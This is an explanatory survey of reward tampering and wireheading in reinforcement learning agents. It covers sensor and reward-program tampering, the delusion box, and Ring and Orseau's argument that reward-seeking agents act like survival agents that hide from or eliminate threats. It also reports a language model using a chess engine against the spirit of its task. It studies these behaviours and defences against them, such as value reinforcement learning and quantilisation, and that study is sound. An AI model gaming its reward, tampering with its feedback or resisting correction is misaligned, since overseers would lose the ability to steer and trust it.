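# Reward tampering and wireheading in reinforcement learning agents, and their thin connection to impact penalties

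## What reward tampering and wireheading are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal, called the reward. Designers choose the reward so that a high total corresponds to doing a task well, such as cleaning a floor or driving a passenger to the right destination. In reward tampering, the agent raises its reward by interfering with whatever produces the signal, so the reward no longer reflects how well the task is done. Wireheading is the most direct form, in which an agent stimulates its own reward signal.

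Reward tampering and wireheading matter because reward is one of the main ways people steer learning systems. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) asked whether sufficiently capable agents will always find ways to shortcut the reward signal. They thought agents at the time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously, but expected tampering to become more common as agents became more capable.

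### The reinforcement learning loop

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does next based on what it has observed. Learning means adjusting the policy to get more reward.

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s), which assigns a number to each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

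Everitt and colleagues use a small grid as their running example. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them, and at every step it receives

reward = diamonds in the goal area − rocks in the goal area.

Suppose the goal area starts out empty and the episode lasts ten steps. A policy that pushes a diamond into the goal at step 4 and leaves it there earns 1 at each step from 4 to 10, for a total of 7. A policy that also pushes in a rock at step 6 earns 1 at steps 4 and 5 and nothing after that, for a total of 2. The agent only has to compare these totals to end up with the better policy, so it doesn't need a concept of a diamond.

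Many algorithms also give less weight to later rewards by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. A low γ makes the agent short-sighted. If γ is 0.9 and step 1 has full weight, the diamond policy is worth 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … + 0.9⁹, or about 3.8, instead of 7.

### The parts of the reward process

A working system has to compute the reward R(s), which the textbook model takes as given. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that even a reward as abstract as the score in a board game has to be computed by a sensor or a set of transistors. The reward process is the whole apparatus that turns the state of the world into the agent's reward. It typically has three parts, and an agent could interfere with any of them.

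| Part | What it does | How an agent could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Collect information about the state of the world | A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess shuts its eyes |
| Reward function | Turns that information into a number, usually as a program on a nearby computer | An agent with access to the computer makes the program return its maximum |
| Updates from people | Correct or retrain the reward function | An agent forges the manufacturer's wireless update, or hides from the people who would correct it |

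Most of these examples are thought experiments, but the one about the program has a partly real counterpart. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use this bug to set the score directly.

People are part of the reward process when their judgments feed into it. Amodei and colleagues find this case especially worrying because it gives the agent an incentive to coerce or harm those people. A milder version may already exist. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to get more "likes". If they do, and if their intended task is to serve useful content, Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering.

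Reward function tampering is interference with the program that computes the reward, or with the feedback that trains that program. It includes both blocking and forging corrections. Input tampering leaves the reward function alone but falsifies the information it receives. An example is the delusion box, a device in formal models that lets an agent choose its own observations.

All of this depends on the distinction between observed and intended reward. The observed reward is the number the agent receives. The intended reward is the number it would receive if the designers could see the true state of the world and score it exactly as they wished. When the robot blocks its own vision in a filthy office, the observed reward is high and the intended reward is low. The agent learns only from the observed reward, and usually no computer stores the intended one.

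### Why the reward has to be within reach

An agent can tamper with its reward only if its actions take effect in the same world where the reward is computed. A program that learns chess in a simulator can only move pieces. No sequence of legal moves changes the code that decides who has won, unless that code has a bug that lets moves alter it, as in Super Mario. An office robot might be able to tamper because its camera, computer and supervisor are all in the building where it works.

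The situation is clearest in online learning, where the agent keeps learning while in use. Everitt and colleagues model this case. They expect many of their results to apply to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but they don't work out the details.

A small change to the grid of rocks and diamonds can make tampering the better strategy. Suppose a terminal in one corner runs the reward program, and the agent needs until step 8 to reach it and rewrite the program, after which it receives 10 at every step, starting with step 8. Without discounting, tampering earns a total reward of 30, compared with 7 for doing the intended task. With γ at 0.9, the totals are about 13 and 3.8. With γ at 0.5, tampering earns less than the intended task, 0.14 against 0.25, because its reward comes too late to count for much. Discounting is weak protection, though, because moving the terminal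 one step closer makes tampering better again, by 0.29 to 0.25.

The mathematics does not mark the 30 as illegitimate. Amodei and colleagues make the same point about an agent that finds a programming error in its reward function. From the agent's point of view, the error is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works".

### The rats of Olds and Milner

The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction. Larry Niven used it in stories from 1969 onwards for people addicted to an electric current in the brain's pleasure centre, and he cited experiments on rats as the precedent. James Olds and Peter Milner did the first such experiments at McGill University and reported them in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954).

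The discovery was an accident. According to Olds, an electrode meant for the midbrain missed its target, and the rat carrying it kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received a mild shock to the brain. An X-ray suggested that the electrode was in or near the septal area, towards the front of the brain, but nobody ever verified its position. Thompson (1999) quotes Olds's account at length in *James Olds*, and Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022) retell part of it in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*.

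Olds then put the rat on a T-shaped runway after it had gone 24 hours without food. Both arms had mash at the end, and the current came on halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to run to that spot, where it stopped and never went on to the food. Another rat, given a lever that switched on the current, pressed it about once every five seconds.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) measured how strong the effect was. When the pedal did nothing, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. When it delivered a rewarding current, they pressed it at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 times at the most sensitive brain sites. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats running for brain stimulation put up with far more pain than hungry rats running for food.

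Later retellings go further than this. Everitt and colleagues, for instance, write that the rats forgot to eat and sleep. The record is more mixed:

- A rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours. Then it slept, and afterwards it started again at the same rate.
- A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times when it had one hour a day at the pedal, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the whole 24 hours. Olds took this as a sign of genuine satiation.
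- The first rat to use a lever pressed about seven more times after the experimenter cut the current, and then fell asleep.

The claim that rats will starve rather than leave the lever comes from a separate series of experiments, which *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015) discusses.

It is also unclear whether the rats enjoyed the stimulation. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, separates "wanting", the pull towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it, and argues that such electrodes may have produced a lot of wanting and little liking. This hardly matters for the comparison with machines, since reward in reinforcement learning is a number and the theory makes no assumption about pleasure.

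The experimenters, not the rats, set up the direct control of reward. They put the wire in, and in the 1958 apparatus they placed the pedal where a rat would step on it whenever it looked out of the box's only opening. The experiments are therefore good evidence that an animal that has come upon direct control of its reward will keep using it, sometimes at the expense of food, but they are no evidence that an animal or a program would work out in advance that such control exists and look for it.

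### A boat, a shower and a rewritten program

The best-known example of an agent that earns reward in an unintended way involves no tampering. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The scoring code worked as written, but the score was a poor choice. DeepMind (2020) explains that rewarding the targets as steps towards the goal changed which behaviour was optimal.

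*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot with a different problem. The robot discovers that it gets the maximum reward when it stands in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. The reward function may be sensible, but the signal is wrong in one place. Neither the designers nor the robot sought this the first time. If a pipe burst over the robot while it was vacuuming, the false reading would be reward corruption without tampering. A robot that keeps going back to the shower is harder to classify. The 2021 definition depends on what the agent causes rather than what it understands, so on a strict reading the robot tampers even if it has no notion of a sensor.

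An agent might replace the contents of the file containing its reward function with a large constant. This is reward tampering under any definition, and most authors would also call it wireheading.

### How authors use the words

The literature has no agreed vocabulary. Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" both for gaming a badly chosen objective and for seizing the reward mechanism, and treat wireheading as one variety of it. The 2017 paper groups the boat, the shower and the hijacked channel together as "reward corruption". Everitt and colleagues (2021) use "reward tampering" more narrowly, for improper influence on the reward process, which excludes cases like the boat, where the agent merely exploits the function it has. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define reward hacking as occurring when optimising an imperfect stand-in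 for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. A stand-in is "unhackable" if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward.

The meaning of "reward hacking" has widened again with language models. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that the term now covers both exploiting a faulty reward during training and cheating on a task set in a prompt, where there may be no reward. The essay suggests keeping "reward hacking" for the first and calling the second "task gaming".

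Even when the term is settled, applying it requires knowing what the designers wanted. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's model Astra had access to a chess engine and was told that it was being evaluated on its "ability" to play chess. The model used the engine in all 20 games, but in 1 of 10 after Hoang changed the wording to "your own reasoning". Hoang concludes that the original instruction was ambiguous and that the model may not have knowingly broken a rule. A commenter, Brendan Long, replied that this doesn't help users much, because they need to know before they ask that the system will do what they mean.

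From here on, "reward hacking" means getting reward in any unintended way, including the boat example. "Reward tampering" has its narrower 2021 meaning, and "wireheading" means direct stimulation of the reward signal, except where an author under discussion uses it more loosely.

A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and the reward function does not cover. For example, a robot might knock over a vase that stands on the shortest path. Side effects can occur even when the reward process is working correctly. The usual remedy is an impact penalty, which subtracts reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world.

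## The delusion box: ideal agents that control their own inputs

Olds and Milner's rats gained direct control of their reward by accident. To find out whether a program would seek such control deliberately, theorists study ideal agents, which have unlimited computing power and plan perfectly from what they have observed. If an ideal agent prefers tampering to doing its task, the cause must be its objective, because its reasoning has no flaws.

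Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined giving four ideal agents a delusion box. They argued that the agents seeking reward, goals or correct predictions would use the box, but the one seeking knowledge would not.

### AIXI and its relatives

All four agents are variations on AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a formal standard for general intelligence. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible description of the world and represents each one as a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. After each observation, AIXI discards every program whose output doesn't match its experience. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward according to the remaining programs.

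No computer can carry out this calculation exactly. Ring and Orseau accept this because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, and that guarantee helps in reasoning about the limits of real agents.

If h is the history of actions and observations so far, the value of taking action a, and the value of the history itself, are

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

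Here ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent gives to observation o after action a, u(h) is the utility of the history, and w is the weight of that time step. The four agents differ only in u and w.

| Agent | Utility | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward, from 0 to 1, contained in the latest observation | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations meet a set goal, which can happen only once, and 0 otherwise | All steps, but each step of delay halves the value |
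| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicts its next observation correctly, and 0 otherwise | The next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the total weight of the programs that still fit the history | Only the step m steps ahead |

### How the box works

The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment. Each action combines an ordinary action on the inner environment with a program for the box to run. The inner environment produces an observation, the box applies the program to it, and the agent receives the result. At the start, the box passes observations through unchanged.

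The box stands for any way a capable agent might interfere with its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. For the reward-seeking agent, using the box is both wireheading and input tampering, because its reward is part of its observation. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the box a precise analogy to the rat experiment for reward-seeking agents, and a natural extrapolation for agents without a reward signal.

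The agent has to learn from experience that the box exists. Its decision depends on P, the probability it assigns to the box existing.

### When the reward-seeking agent uses the box

Suppose the agent programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. The agent then receives 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so using the box is worth at least P per step.

Now suppose the agent leaves the box alone. Let r be the reward it then expects in a world that has a box. In a world without one, it can receive at most 1. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most

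P · r + (1 − P) · 1 = 1 − P(1 − r).

Using the box is the better choice once P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r). Collecting the terms in P gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r).

With r = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. With r = 0.9 it is about 0.91, and it approaches 1 as r does. An agent that already earns almost the maximum has little to gain from the box, so it needs to be almost certain that the box exists.

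The calculation gives the latest point at which the agent switches, because both estimates are as unfavourable to the box as possible. An agent that expected to earn r whether or not there was a box would switch once P exceeded r, so in the first example it would switch at 0.5 instead of 0.67.

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P to rise as high as their argument needs. Two demonstrations in *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper on software that runs approximations of AIXI in small grid worlds, show how much depends on this assumption. In one of them, the agent normally earned 100 whenever a dispenser released a reward and lost 1 for each step it walked. A special tile would replace every later reward with about 10¹⁶. The agent searched for the dispenser until the tile came within its planning horizon of six steps, then went straight to the tile and did nothing useful afterwards.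 Since the agent had never visited the tile, its model must already have predicted what the tile would do, so the demonstration shows the agent planning to use the tile but not discovering its effect.

In the other demonstration, the agent started with a strong but false belief that the neighbouring squares were traps. It stayed in its corner for the whole run, because it lost 1 unit of reward per step by waiting and expected to lose 5 per step forever in a trap. An agent with such a belief would never discover a delusion box.

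### Faking goals and predictions

The goal-seeking agent judges success only by its observations, so it values faked observations as much as real ones. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal has length n, and meeting the goal without the box takes k actions. Since each step of delay halves the value, using the box is worth at least P · 2⁻ⁿ and doing the task is worth at most 2⁻ᵏ. The agent therefore uses the box if P > 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If the task takes ten steps and the fake takes three, the threshold is 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1 percent. If both take equally long, this argument does not show that the agent would prefer the box.

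The prediction-seeking agent gains from the box because an artificial world is easier to predict than the real one. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the possible worlds, by weight, so the number of mistakes needed to learn something is roughly the negative logarithm of its starting weight. Learning a true world with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ takes about 1,000 mistakes, but if the worlds that contain a box have a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰, the agent needs only about 20 to conclude that it has a box. It can then program the box to output endless zeros and never make another mistake.

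Both of these agents blind themselves, because they have to replace their observations. The reward-seeking agent needs to change only the reward and can let all other information through. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who keeps the ability to reason and perceive.

### Why the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone

The knowledge-seeking agent does best by using its observations to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Output from the box is little help, because the agent wrote the program and can predict what it will produce. At most, the agent learns that it has a box, which is true in many different worlds, and it needs observations from the inner environment to tell those worlds apart. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that an agent can easily fake rewards but can't give itself new knowledge,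 because it already knows what it would be supplying.

The formal claim is narrower than this explanation suggests. It is only that an agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment will not use the box consistently. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes explicit the further condition that the programs in the box must be unable to generate random observations. Random output is unpredictable, so the agent would mistake it for information.

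Noise can distract an agent even without a delusion box. Orseau conceded in the interview that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic worlds and might stare at a detuned television forever, which "one could well consider" a form of self-delusion. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduces a replacement that values what it learns about the world and doesn't count noise as information. In an *AIXIjs* test with a source of random observations next to the starting square, two agents that seek improbable observations stayed to watch the noise, while the 2013 agent explored the grid as usual.

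Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that people usually build an agent to do something other than explore, and proposes instead to compute utility from the agent's learned model of the world. Curiosity is also not necessarily safe. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that an agent that tries to reduce its uncertainty and keep its options open will acquire power over its surroundings even when this brings no immediate reward.

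### When the world can change the agent's code

In the cases discussed so far, nothing in the world could alter the agent's own program. AIXI assumes this. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game.

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau instead place the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. They also define a survival agent, which receives a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They claim that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent.

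As long as its code is intact, the reward-seeking agent sets the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. If something overwrites the code, the rewards stop. Over 100 steps, an agent that stays intact earns 100, and one that loses its code after 40 steps earns 40, regardless of how well the original task is going. Maximizing reward therefore means staying intact for as long as possible.

This depends on three special conditions:

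- The agent's program can be only the original or one particular "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box output 0.
- The box can change the reward without hiding any other information from the agent, so the agent can still see threats coming.
- The agent already knows how its environment works. Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would end up behaving the same way, but they don't prove it.

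The condition about the simpleton matters most. If the environment could also replace the agent with a different program that kept the box at 1, the rewards would continue without the original code. The agent would then have reason to protect the box's setting but no particular reason to protect itself. Ring and Orseau nevertheless think the result applies more generally, and write that real reward-seeking agents could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances".

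Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments", and reserve the words "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. Hibbard also notes that the arguments about the delusion box look formal but are not complete proofs.

A survival agent is not necessarily passive. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use its box, and could make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. A reward-seeking agent would have the same options. However, a survival agent may stop exploring. If it comes to think an action is likely enough to delete its code, even for a single step, it will never try that action again and so will never notice if the danger has passed.

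Researchers have since built more careful models of agents that are part of their world. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of a version of AIXI that can reason about environments as complex as itself. But it still assumes unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how it would handle improving its own code.

### Value reinforcement learning

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) accept that an agent that maximizes reward will wirehead. They propose an agent that instead treats reward as evidence about what its designers want. The agent assumes that a true utility function assigns a value to every state of the world, and it uses its rewards to infer that function.

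In their model the agent takes one action, which leads to a state s. A human or a program judges the state and gives it the intended reward, but the agent sees only the observed reward r. It has two sets of beliefs:

- B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s.
- C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. Adding up C(u) over all the functions that give state s the value r yields C(r | s), the probability that r is what the state really deserves.

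B and C should assign the same probability to every reward as long as the sensors work, but they differ when the agent tampers with its sensors. Suppose a chess-playing agent can receive −1, 0 or 1 and has no idea which positions are good. Then C(1 | s) is 1/3. If the agent has rigged its sensor to report 1, it can be sure of observing 1, so B(1 | s) is 1.

The constraint makes use of this gap. The agent may take an action only if

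B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s to which the action might lead. The designers don't have to list the forbidden actions, or find out from the agent's internal workings whether it has altered a sensor.

Without the constraint, treating the reward as evidence does not prevent tampering. Everitt and Hutter show this with a chess agent that has two theories. The first, with probability 2/3, is that losing is worth −1, and the second, with probability 1/3, is that losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The unconstrained agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report 1. It treats the false report as proof that losing is good, so it gives this plan a value of 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position. In general, the unconstrained agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-seeking agent would.

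Under the constraint, the agent can't expect an action to shift its beliefs about the true utility function in any particular direction. Averaged over the rewards it might observe, its later beliefs equal its present ones:

Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = C(u).

It can still learn from the reward that actually arrives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge: seeing the milk should change your mind about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. The value of an action then becomes

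V(a) = Σₛ,ᵤ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s).

The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so a higher reading has no value in itself. In the chess example, losing is now worth 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter also tried the idea in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. The ordinary agent always chose a sensor stuck at the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the constraint limited the other agent to the states in which the sensor worked properly.

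The proof rests on demanding assumptions and covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It requires the two sets of beliefs to agree whenever the sensors work, and how to ensure this in general is an open question. In the toy model, the agent could work out C(u) from two states that the researchers knew to be free of tampering. The proof also shows only that the agent has no incentive to tamper. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral chess position because 0 is the correct reading there. Everitt and Hutter assume that sensors fail only when the agent deliberately interferes with them. In 2017 Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved that treating reward as evidence can fail when some states give false readings.

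The choice of possible utility functions also matters. Suppose one candidate values each state at whatever the sensor reports. Every reward the agent could receive is consistent with this candidate, whether or not the sensor works, and an agent that gave it much weight would again have a reason to tamper. Everitt and Hutter can exclude such functions by allowing only those that ignore the state of the sensor, but the designers must then separate the sensor from the rest of the world in the agent's model, which may be difficult if the model is a neural network.

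The constraint is also very strict. It applies to every state an action might lead to, so it would forbid an action with a one-in-a-million chance of jamming the sensor at its maximum. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the constraint could apply on average instead, and whether the result would still hold if the two sets of beliefs matched only approximately.

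## The corrupt reward model: a signal that is wrong in some states

Value reinforcement learning relies on sensors that fail only when the agent interferes with them. The robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower is an exception, because it first gets the false reading by accident. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues proposed a model that covers such cases, in which the reward is wrong in some states for whatever reason. They asked how much of the intended reward an agent can still collect.

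### True and observed reward

A corrupt reward Markov decision process adds one element to the ordinary kind. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which is the intended reward. A corruption function C turns it into the reward the agent observes:

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)).

The subscript means that the corruption depends on the state. In most states C leaves the reward unchanged, but in the shower it returns 1, whatever the true reward. The error is the same on every visit to the shower, so it doesn't average out as random noise would.

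The agent is judged by its regret, which is the true reward the best policy would have collected minus the true reward the agent collected. Regret per time step lies between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't know which of many possible worlds it is in, so the theorems concern its worst-case regret, the highest regret across those worlds.

Without further assumptions about which true reward functions and corruption functions are possible, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. By the "no free lunch" theorem, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

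Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in both the kitchen and the shower. In one possible world, the kitchen's true reward is 1 and the shower's is 0, and in another these are reversed. If the robot spends a share p of its time in the kitchen and the rest in the shower, its regret per step is 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least 0.5, half the maximum of 1. The general proof similarly pairs each world with one in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r but the corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same, so whatever the agent gains in one world it loses in the other.

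### Reward as evidence

Everitt and colleagues therefore limit the corruption. Some states are safe, meaning that the designers have made sure the reward there is correct, perhaps because the agent is back in the lab. Of the remaining, risky states, at most q are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can reach any state from any other, can stay where it is, and has plenty of good states to choose from. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a fifth have 0.8 or more, and so on.

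Even under these assumptions, an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximize the true reward can still do badly. With n risky states, of which only two are corrupt, there are sets of possible worlds in which its long-run regret is 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.9 for 10 risky states and 0.99 for 100. An ordinary agent that maximizes observed reward does equally badly.

To see why, suppose the agent has visited every state and settled on state A as the most promising. Now take another world with the same observed rewards, where A has the lowest true reward, 1/n, and the state that looks worst has a true reward of 1. Only those two states are corrupt. The agent has the same experiences as before, so it settles on A again and loses 1 − 1/n at every step.

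The theorem shows that such sets of worlds exist, not that every realistic problem is one of them. It also requires the agent's beliefs to favour one state over all others at the end of exploration, though nearly all starting beliefs meet this condition. The two worlds give the agent identical evidence, so it needs different data rather than better reasoning.

### Decoupled feedback

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state. If the reward it observes in the shower is inflated, it cannot check that reward against observations from other states. Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn about the reward of one state while it is in another.

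Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states, each worth either 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt, meaning that information the agent receives there may be false, whether it is about that state or the other one.

| Feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
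| Decoupled | The rewards are (0, 1) | The rewards are (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would make both readings false. With decoupled feedback, any true rewards other than (0, 1) would mean that both states were corrupt, so the agent knows the true rewards are (0, 1).

The general theorem guarantees that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if, for each one, at least one of these conditions holds:

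- The agent can observe its reward from a safe state.
- The agent can observe its reward from more than 2q different states.

Under the second condition, a majority vote identifies the true reward, because at most q of the observations are wrong. The two-state example does not meet this condition, since it has two observers and 2q is also 2. The agent can still identify the true reward there because the two observations agree. If they had conflicted, it would have needed a third.

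The average regret of an agent that treats reward as evidence shrinks to zero once the agent knows the true rewards. The proof uses random exploration, and its upper bound on the time this takes is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps for an open five-by-five grid with five actions. A better exploration method would presumably need far fewer.

Some ways of teaching agents come closer to meeting the conditions than others. A supervisor who carefully evaluates situations while the agent is in the lab provides observations from a safe state. Stories about good and bad behaviour can describe almost any state, and the agent can encounter them in many places. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward from a supervisor's actions, is a borderline case because those actions mostly provide information about nearby states.

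Researchers had disagreed about whether agents of this last kind could wirehead. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one does something similar. Whenever the agent is in state 2, it misperceives the supervisor's action as one that favours state 2. Its observations in both states would be the same if the supervisor really preferred state 2. If the agent considers corruption less likely than that preference, it stays in state 2 forever.

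The theorem suits errors that depend on where the agent is, such as those from a wet sensor, but not a supervisor with a consistent bias, whose judgments would be wrong from every state. A related method for deep learning, decoupled approval, collects feedback on actions other than the one the agent takes.

### Quantilisation

When richer feedback isn't available, the agent can optimise less hard. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among the better options instead of always taking the best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the motivation with an agent that is given the task of making money on the stock market and might crash the market in the process, because its objective doesn't penalise a crash.

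In the version for corrupt rewards, the agent wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

Let m be the number of states that reach the threshold. At most q of them are corrupt, so the agent picks a sound one with probability at least 1 − q/m and then earns at least δ per step. Its average true reward is therefore at least

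δ(1 − q/m).

A higher threshold means better sound states but fewer of them, which raises the chance of picking a corrupt one. For simplicity, treat all states as risky and write |S| for their number. The assumption about good states then makes m at least (1 − δ)|S|. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and the regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the limit is about 0.06. If 4 percent are corrupt, the threshold is 0.8 and the limit is 0.36.

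Randomness helps here because an optimiser seeks out the corrupt states. If corruption were spread randomly across states, choosing states at random would bring no benefit.

The kind of randomness also matters. Suppose one action leads to a sound state worth almost 1, and 99 others lead to a corrupt state that appears to be worth exactly 1. An agent that picks actions at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. A quantiliser picks at random between the two states, so it has an even chance of ending up in the sound one.

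### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested these agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9. Empty tiles gave 0.1, and walking into a wall gave no reward. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps.

Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the long-term reward of each action and usually takes the best one. In this experiment it took a random action 10 percent of the time. The softmax version can choose any action but favours those with higher estimates.

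| Agent | Observed reward, 4 goals | True reward, 4 goals | True reward, 1 goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.657 | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 | 0.378 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 | 0.133 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 | 0.049 |

With four goals, Q-learning and the quantilisers observed almost the same reward, but Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilisers' runs varied widely around their averages, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39, because a quantiliser that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

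The results with one goal are much worse. At δ = 0.8, only two tiles reach the threshold, so an agent that follows the definition should pick the goal half the time and average about 0.45. The measured value was 0.049, which is also below the minimum of 0.4 that the formula δ(1 − q/m) guarantees. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the program probably differed from the agent in the theorem.

### When the bound is worthless

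If q is at least as large as m, every state above the threshold could be corrupt, and the bound allows a true reward of zero. This happens when good states are rare or false readings are common.

The bound also weakens when the agent can't earn reward by staying in one place. For this case, Everitt and colleagues define a general quantiliser that samples among policies that draw their reward from different states. Sampling evenly among high-reward policies would not solve the problem, because many of them may lead to the same corrupt state. The guarantee is still weak for an agent that spends most of its time travelling between rewards, and the method is too demanding to run in practice.

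Reward function tampering fits the model badly. If a robot can permanently rewrite its reward program, the state must record whether it has done so. This doubles the number of states, and the reward may be false throughout the rewritten half. With half of all states corrupt, the formula allows a regret of up to 0.91. A majority vote would need more observers than there are states, so only safe states could help. Everitt and colleagues also leave open what happens when the agent's actions can change the corruption function, for instance by building a delusion box.

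They nevertheless suggest that quantilisation may make wireheading less likely, since overriding a sensor may take a deliberate sequence of actions that few policies contain. The agent benefits from that rarity only if it samples behaviours according to how likely they were initially.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Taylor's original quantiliser does this. It ranks human demonstrations by the reward they earn and picks at random from the top fraction f, as Carey explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019). No action can be more than 1/f times as likely as it was among the demonstrations. If people tamper once in a million cases, an agent that samples from the top 1 percent will tamper at most once in 10,000.

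Quantilising gives a guarantee when the stated reward can only overestimate the true one. If the average hidden loss in the demonstrations is at most k, the quantiliser's average hidden loss is at most k/f. When the stated reward can also underestimate the true one without limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

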